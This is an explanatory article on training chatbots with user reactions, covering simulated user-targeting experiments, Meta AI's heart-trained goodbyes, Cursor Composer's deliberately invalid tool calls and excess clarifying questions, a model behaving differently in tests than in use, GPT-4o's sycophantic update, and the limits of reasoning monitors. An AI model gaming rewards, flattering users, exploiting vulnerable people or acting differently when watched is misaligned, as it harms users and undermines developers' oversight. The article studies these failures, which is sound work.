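An A/B test based on user satisfaction could be even more misleading. Gameable users would give the new version higher ratings and other users would rate it about the same, so the average would rise. The gameable users would be the ones at risk, but they would be clicking thumbs up and might not complain until much later. The developer could still change the training objective or restore an earlier version, but would have no reason to do so without noticing the problem.

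One reader of the researchers' post suggested repeating the tests with each user's stored notes included. The researchers replied that this would probably be affordable and would catch some but not all of the harmful behavior.

Reading the model's reasoning is another possible check. When the researchers asked the therapy chatbot to reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that similar justifications led a small monitoring model to approve some answers it had correctly flagged without the reasoning. A larger monitor rarely made this mistake.

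### Do real users give this kind of feedback?

Because the researchers told their simulated users what to reward, the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many people give it. They also acknowledged that some situations were unrealistic, such as booking software that always fails and risky behavior that always turns out well. They didn't retrain a chatbot on real users' votes, partly because doing so could have been unethical. The chatbot was small even for 2024, but harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

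*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about real users. The researchers used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for answers that could distort a user's beliefs or take over personal judgments and decisions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk from such answers received thumbs up more often than average.

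This makes it more plausible that some people reward answers that are bad for them. But users choose which conversations to rate, and the software usually measured potential harm because it couldn't see what happened afterward. The study also doesn't show that Claude learned to target anyone. Severe vulnerability was about a sixth as common in the study as gameable users were in the 2% experiment, though a million conversations would still include more than 3,000 such cases.

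Williams and Carroll's team had also cited a study with real people as support, but that evidence has become weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on human preferences made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. A later check by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that in a reading task, the training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that supplied the rewards was given no story at all, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded convincing.

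Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected these problems in one version of the task and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the misleading behavior. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming task. They still think training on users' reactions can encourage a model to mislead people, and note that this has happened in live products. But their findings remove much of the support that research with real people had given the 2024 experiment.

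### Can developers detect targeting now?

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied a different cause of targeting in 15 newer models. They gave the models, acting as customer-service chatbots, a hidden instruction to promote an option that the model would not normally recommend, such as a $150 travel voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve of the models used a customer's distress or money problems to argue for that option. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

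These chatbots were following instructions, so the study doesn't replicate the effect of training on votes, but it does measure how hard such behavior is to spot. Judge models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy in identifying replies that exploited a customer's situation, where guessing would score 50%. Models that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

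Williams and Carroll have since worked on a way for developers to find problems before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write a new one. Other models then checked the new answers for bad behavior. Unlike a standard test, this method can include whatever real users have revealed about themselves in the conversation.

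The team analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half, and the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them. Predictions from OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were right in 7. The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking that was 21 times as common as predicted.

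The team set a threshold of about 3 cases per 100,000 answers for detecting a new kind of misbehavior. A chatbot that gave harmful answers in one conversation in 300 would have a rate of more than 300 per 100,000, so a sample of this size should contain plenty of examples. However, the method covers only one new answer per conversation, and excludes temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also depends on the checking models recognizing the harm, and GPT-4o-mini often missed it when the booking chatbot talked people out of their trips.

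## Meta AI and Cursor: training on users' reactions in live products

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users. Meta and Cursor have trained on real users' reactions and described some of what went wrong. In 2025 Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to earn more heart emojis, and these versions began saying goodbye too often. In 2026 Cursor reported that its coding agent, Composer, had learned to avoid bad scores by asking questions instead of writing code. Outsiders can't check either company's account against the underlying data.

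### Predicting hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. Han, Chen and colleagues chose this signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) because it correlated with users returning. New users who hearted a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the figure was 5%. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and return more often.

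The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They included extra replies with hearts to bring these to 10% of the data. This made the model's predicted probabilities far too high for the real product, but training only required it to rank replies correctly.

Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example. Most users ignore the button most of the time, so in training, a good answer that nobody hearted counted the same as a bad one. The researchers read the hearted replies and found encouraging messages, happy endings to conversations, and factual answers that seemed correct to the user. The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

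The reward model predicted hearts well. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, so the comparison couldn't show what would happen once a chatbot was trained to produce whatever the reward model scored highly.

### Three weights for hearts

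Han and colleagues combined the heart model with one that predicted which answers hired annotators would find more helpful and another that penalized unsafe answers. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, a reward model chose the best, and training made the chatbot more likely to give similar answers.

Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The safety model, for example, scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, while the heart model scored answers to ordinary users' prompts. So an answer that the heart model scored highly didn't also have to score well on helpfulness.

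The researchers weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three versions, and changed only the weight for hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Meta's internal review board had judged the study to pose minimal risk.

| Weight for hearts | Share of total weight | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
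|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 23% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million replies, from 1,000 to 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from less than 1% to almost 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

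As hearts received more weight, each point of improvement in hearts came with a larger loss of helpfulness. The first 9.7 points came with a 4-point drop in helpfulness, or about 0.4 per point gained, and the next 18.3 came with a further 12-point drop, or about 0.66 per point gained. Han and colleagues thought some trade-off was unavoidable, because using part of a fixed amount of training for hearts leaves less for everything else. The paper's introduction says hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

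It's also hard to know how much worse the answers were. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on pairwise choices, and only the differences between such a model's scores have a clear meaning. The percentages show that the heavier weight reduced helpfulness more, but an answer that scores 16% lower isn't necessarily 16% less useful.

### Why goodbyes earned hearts

People often give a heart to the last message of a conversation that went well. Suppose a chatbot helps someone with a job application, then wishes them luck and says goodbye. The user may give the goodbye a heart because of the earlier help, but the heart is recorded as a reaction to the goodbye. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.

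The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, and the chatbot learned to produce them in conversations that weren't ending. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the version with the most weight on hearts kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only in the version with a weight of 0.3, and said the version with 0.1 struck a healthy balance. But the 0.1 version seems to have had a milder form of reward hacking too. It said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original, and in one of their examples it answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting.

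Goodbyes probably account for only a small part of the extra hearts. Out of every million replies, the version with the heaviest weight produced about 21,000 more that contained "bye". If those replies earned hearts at twice the usual rate, they would have added about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. This estimate excludes farewells that don't use the word, but a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, probably contributed more than goodbyes did.

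Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the same uses that had received the most hearts in the training data. People who wanted company therefore strongly influenced the chatbot's tone, including for people who asked practical questions.

The researchers had guarded against a more familiar exploit by checking that the reward model didn't favor long answers. Reply length hardly changed, but this check couldn't detect the goodbyes.

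### Refusals and the meaning of a heart

Users rarely reward a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the heart model gave some proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried using a safety classifier to remove the examples that taught it to do this, but the improvement was marginal, so they left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. That reward didn't fully counteract them, since safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts.

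Collecting more heart reactions wouldn't solve this problem, because a user who wants dangerous instructions really does disagree with a company that refuses to give them. The company has to settle the conflict by choosing how much weight the reactions get in training, or by setting a rule that the reactions can't override.

Han and colleagues also said that training on hearts was harder to interpret than ordinary preference training, because users rather than researchers define the signal. Companies give hired annotators guidelines, so they know roughly what a high rating is supposed to mean, but nobody tells users what a heart means. It can express agreement, gratitude, affection or the end of a conversation. Meta chose how much hearts should count without knowing exactly what it was rewarding. The researchers later worked out part of what hearts had rewarded by reading replies and using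 software to measure positive tone, but they cautioned that these methods don't scale and miss subtler changes.

They suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness model also scores the answer highly. A goodbye could then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting. They left this idea for future work.

### Limits on Meta's character chatbots

Another Meta team, which builds the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided against using such signals as a direct target. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. The team's stated goal was engagement. It released eight of the versions from July 2024, when the characters launched publicly, to April 2025, and seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

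Version 12 was the exception. The team used two reward models to compare each version's answers with those of its predecessor. The one trained on public conversations rated version 12's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, which was unusually high. The one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less. Training had produced answers that the first reward model overrated. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

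Nie and colleagues also found that models trained to predict thumbs up had several biases. Users tended not to reward an early clarifying question but did reward the concrete answer that followed, so the models scored long answers higher than questions. Users also gave thumbs up at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common. OpenAI had similar trouble with thumbs-up data in GPT-4o. Meta's team kept using the predictions to help choose good examples for an earlier stage of training, but not as a score for the chatbot to maximize.

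Removing the reward for a behavior doesn't always stop the behavior. In one experiment, the team stripped all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so the scores couldn't favor emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on judgments collected up to September 2024 was right 61% of the time on live-chat comparisons from that period, but only 50% of the time on those from November, no better than guessing. The characters' replies were also changing, so the drop may not mean that people's tastes changed that fast. Either way, a developer who keeps updating a chatbot needs new judgments of the current version, and Cursor has shortened the cycle of collecting feedback and updating the model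 to hours.

### Cursor's first live-trained product

Cursor began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained it on these choices, using a simplified reward:

- 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
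- 0 if Tab suggests nothing

If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Tab therefore does better by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor can make Tab suggest more or less often by changing the reward values. The real reward also depends on the length of a suggestion and whether Tab can make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

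The training method uses people's reactions to a model's own suggestions to estimate how to change that model. So after each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which provided plenty of data.

The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. With the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users would have accepted about as many as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The main benefit was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

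### How Cursor retrains Composer

Composer does larger jobs, such as reading files, running commands and changing code in several places. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions, but a simulated user is much harder to build than a simulated computer. Jackson and colleagues therefore added training on live use, in a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version.
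2. The company turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions into reward signals.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's parameters.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and begins again.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how uncertain the figures are.

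The tests before release have two weaknesses. First, they can miss a decline that is too small to be significant in any one version but adds up over many. If every version made 0.5% fewer edits than the one before, a week of five-hour cycles would reduce editing by about 15%. Second, Composer may behave differently in a test than it does for users. Federico Cassano of Cursor said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and acts differently in training than in the product. That difference is also a good reason to train on live use.

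### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and its requests to those tools must follow a certain format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid request. Composer learned to send invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty for failing.

Cursor hasn't published its actual numbers, but suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. If Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, its expected score for trying is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. A broken request scores 0, which is better than trying. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken requests as negative examples. A broken request would then score -1 in this example, so trying would be the better choice.

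The second exploit was harder to recognize because it resembled good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive never shifted from asking to editing. Cursor's monitoring showed the rate of editing starting to fall sharply, and the company changed the reward until the rate stabilized. It hasn't explained the quirk or the change.

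Tab's reward is also zero when it makes no suggestion. That works as intended because the programmer can keep typing. But when a user asks Composer to fix a bug and it responds with three questions, the user still has the bug after answering them.

Composer asked too many clarifying questions, but training Meta's character chatbots on thumbs up would have produced too few, because users withheld the thumbs up until they got an answer. In both cases, the reward measured one step of an exchange whose value depended on what happened next.

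### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on live use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores feedback. But they argue that such exploits are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each exploit alerts developers to a flaw in the system.

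Neither of Cursor's examples supports this argument well. Users may have been annoyed to get a broken request instead of a finished job, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance couldn't affect the training. Cursor says it found the problem with the questions through its own monitoring, and doesn't mention complaints.

An agent using the second exploit might even have scored better on the measures in Cursor's A/B test. If an agent makes only safe edits, more of its edits should survive, and it may get fewer complaints about bad code. Cursor needed to track how often Composer made any edits. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for "eager editing", which checks whether the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that asked too many questions could do well on that test, but Cursor's separate test of how the model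 handles ambiguous requests would be more likely to reveal the problem.

Meta's trial is stronger evidence against the argument. Users had rewarded goodbyes, so the chatbot learned to overuse them. The version with the most goodbyes also got the most hearts from users, so a developer who judged the versions by hearts alone would have released that one.

This doesn't prove that people liked the premature goodbyes. Han and colleagues don't report how many hearts those replies received, and they suspected that the behavior could reduce engagement in the long run. But a person irritated by a goodbye could only withhold a heart, and 999 in 1,000 replies get no heart anyway, so the signal couldn't register annoyance.

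Programmers give an AI developer more evidence of whether its product works. They can undo an edit, complain, or repeat a request, and Cursor usually gets this feedback within an hour. Their code also has to run, while someone chatting for company may have no task that can fail. Cursor's argument is therefore more convincing for coding than for conversation, provided that the company counts the negative reactions.

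Even programmers can't report a fault they haven't found. If an edit causes trouble a week later, Cursor may already have released more than 30 newer versions. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer jobs, but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. That should help with faults that are visible at the end of a job, but not with a security hole that nobody notices for months.

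The claim that simulations have exploits of their own is better supported. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports Cursor's warning that Composer 2.5 was more prone to reward hacking because it had trained on many more artificial tasks. Cursor again found the problems with monitoring tools. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, the company had also seen the model start leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using no tool except the terminal. Staff added new rewards to address these behaviors.

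Both companies could therefore correct the exploits they found by changing a weight or a scoring rule. To notice the exploits, someone had to read the replies or track a measure that wasn't part of the reward. Cursor's short cycle lets it release a correction the same day, but gives staff only a few hours to study each version before the next replaces it.

### Other products that learn from use

Few other companies have publicly described retraining a language model on users' reactions this often. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had bought Cursor by July 2026, when it released Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says SpaceXAI trained the model alongside Cursor, but that doesn't establish that Grok learns from programmers' reactions every few hours. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, reports that Musk promised weekly upgrades to an earlier version and asked users for feedback.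 But staff could make these upgrades by editing instructions or fixing software, without training the model on users' reactions.

But other developers can use the method too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to a software framework for training models, shows how to build a training loop like Cursor's from users' decisions to accept or reject code. In the last step, the developer runs an A/B test and releases the new model if users accept more of its suggestions. Meta's most heavily weighted version would have passed an equivalent test based on heart reactions.

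## GPT-4o: the flattering update and the dispute over its withdrawal

A trial of that kind helped persuade OpenAI to release a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. Users in the trial liked it, but after its release many users complained that it flattered them excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days. In August the company tried to retire GPT-4o itself. Users complained that the replacement was cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for another six months.

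### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first statement on the April update, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to the night of April 29, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery or agreement where a user needs honesty or correction).

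Changes that each pass testing on their own can still cause a failure when combined. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and two changes each give the flattering answer an extra 0.12. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores 0.08 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and training starts to favor it. OpenAI has not published its real scores or weights, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

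Long before this, OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", according to another Journal article quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the results, so engineers kept using the method. Some colleagues had warned that using it too much could make the model unsafe.

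### Why the update passed its tests

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

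The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the behavior slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI's checks before release did not include one. Staff therefore had to weigh an impression against good scores and favorable user data, and they chose the data. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

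The A/B test was a poor check on flattery. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between answers, and how people used ChatGPT. A version trained to please users was likely to do well on these measures, as with Meta's heart reactions.

An earlier warning had come from satisfied users and was easy to misread. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators searched for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

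### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it to all users |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Monitored use and feedback |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a rollback that took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Published its first explanation |
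| Friday, May 2 | Published the longer one |

A well-known hacker called Pliny the Liberator posted what were supposedly the system prompts from before and after the fix. Fortune (2025) reported that the earlier one contained instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, OpenAI's instructions encouraged some of the mirroring, separately from anything the model had learned from votes.

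Although users' votes had favored the update, public complaints from users did much to end it. These may have been different people, since the test covered a small number of users and the loudest critics were people who post about AI on X and Reddit. OpenAI's accounts don't say what share of users disliked the update. The same person could also have done both, because a single compliment is pleasant and becomes ridiculous only when the chatbot praises everything, or when screenshots show it praising everyone else too. A thumbs rating covers a single answer, so it can't show that praise has lost its value through repetition.

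The complaints also showed OpenAI what was wrong, whereas a drop in thumbs-up ratings would have shown only that there was a problem. In a screenshot that Fortune described, GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Another user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and GPT-4o replied that it had potential.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI said it had returned users to a version with more balanced answers. That version, called GG inside the company, dated from late March. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because doing so would also have removed improvements in math, science and coding.

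### Do users' votes cause sycophancy?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That may explain why HH was worse than earlier versions, but not why chatbots flatter people in the first place. Research from late 2026 suggests that users' votes contribute less to flattery than people have assumed.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. The models first learned from a large body of text, then imitated example answers, and then went through preference training. The researchers tested whether each copy abandoned a correct answer about math or medicine when the user objected, whether it agreed with opinions the user had stated, and whether it gave people who asked for advice too much validation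 and too little challenge. The table gives the sycophancy scores, in percent, before and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validating people who want advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the model already had at least 92% of its later score before that stage. One of the largest increases came in a final stage, after preference training, that rewards answers with verifiable results. OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose 11.7 points during that stage.

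Yang and colleagues also found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly different training data activated it. On average, the example answers activated it about as strongly as the preference data did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples. Developers choose those examples, so Yang and colleagues argue that developers may deserve more of the blame than the people who vote.

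Their evidence doesn't fully rule out people's votes as a cause of the flattery. In all three model families, the answers that won comparisons activated the pattern more than the answers that lost. Many of the example answers also came from other AI models that had gone through preference training, so a preference for flattery could have passed from people's votes to those models and then into the examples. Yang and colleagues could not check this because the models' developers do not publish their detailed training methods.

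Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined people's choices directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used software to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since confirming a true statement isn't sycophancy. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

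| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap when a claim about morals or relationships was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In every dataset, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the theory that models learn flattery because annotators generally prefer agreement, especially since the preference for the more agreeable answer was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

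The last column makes that conclusion less reassuring for ChatGPT. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena most resembles a live product, and its voters strongly preferred responses that agreed with mistaken claims about morals and relationships. Their overall preference for agreement was also about twice as large when the stakes were high as when they were low.

A weak preference can have more effect as training continues. Developers often use an AI model instead of people to grade answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when the model's grading instructions, or rubric, emphasize a value such as supportiveness. They chose 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

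After 1,000 training steps, small models trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics emphasizing the opposite values and 37.9% for those trained on a neutral rubric. The effect was modest, about two points above neutral, but the gap between the opposing rubrics grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to almost 3 by the end. Rubrics for randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

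Neither study used ChatGPT's votes, so neither shows how those votes affected GPT-4o. The people in these datasets compared answers side by side, whereas ChatGPT users vote on one answer at a time, and those who choose to vote may differ from those who don't. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o repeatedly, so the votes' influence may have built up over successive rounds, as it did in Williams and Carroll's simulations. OpenAI could test the votes' effect by retraining the April version without the thumbs signal. Until it publishes such a comparison, the evidence best supports a mixed explanation in which chatbots become sycophantic early in training and votes can make them more so.

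### Memory and user profiles

The April update had also changed memory. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The largest effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues found involved memory.

They wrote messages from fictional users, many of whom made doubtful claims, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. A profile of someone else made little difference.

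The profile raised agreement by about 4 points instead of 7 when a long conversation about math and science separated it from the message. Long conversations that revealed a person's identity and views also raised agreement, by roughly 2 points, even when they came from a different fictional user. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% of messages from people who seemed open to it.

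The 7-point rise shows that a chatbot can become more sycophantic without any votes or retraining, and tests on accounts with no history would not detect this. Because the researchers designed the messages to tempt models into agreeing, the figure isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The new model validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

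Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described relying on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice a "huge blow". Many objected to losing the choice of model as well as GPT-4o itself, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

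Wu studied the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional connection, 31% the style or quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could give two reasons. GPT-4o mini classified the posts, so the percentages depend partly on its classifications.

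These posts show why campaigners objected, but not how many users agreed with them. Both researchers searched for the campaign's hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that the successors were less empathetic. It suggests that the protest was an expression of grief rather than a rational assessment of lost abilities. That explanation is too simple for the people in Lai's sample who had built their work around GPT-4o. Someone can also reasonably prefer one chatbot's style even if another scores just as well for empathy.

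*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared Japanese and English reactions to the switch and found large differences. It argues that people attached to a model may experience even a safety improvement as the loss of a companion. It recommends gradual changes, clear notice and a short period in which users can choose either model. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o abruptly and introduced a longer overlap only after users objected.

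### Safety concerns about the restored model

Meanwhile, other people were pressing OpenAI to remove GPT-4o. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to the hospital and three who died. By February 2026 a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits, including cases about suicides and a killing. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of delusion it had compiled involved GPT-4o.

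Such cases don't establish how often GPT-4o caused harm. It was the default for more than a year, so it would appear in many reports even if it were no more dangerous than other models. Some users credited it with saving their lives. A man in Arizona told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

OpenAI's figures suggest how many people were at risk. After GPT-5's release, it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 560,000 and 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. These figures cover ChatGPT as a whole and don't show that the chatbot caused the symptoms.

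There is better evidence that GPT-5 was safer. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

In September 2025, after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI began sending some messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Wu notes that the switch could happen in the middle of a conversation. The rerouting let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available while limiting its role in the conversations that worried the company most. It also gave campaigners another grievance, because they could choose GPT-4o and still get an answer from another model.

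### The final retirement

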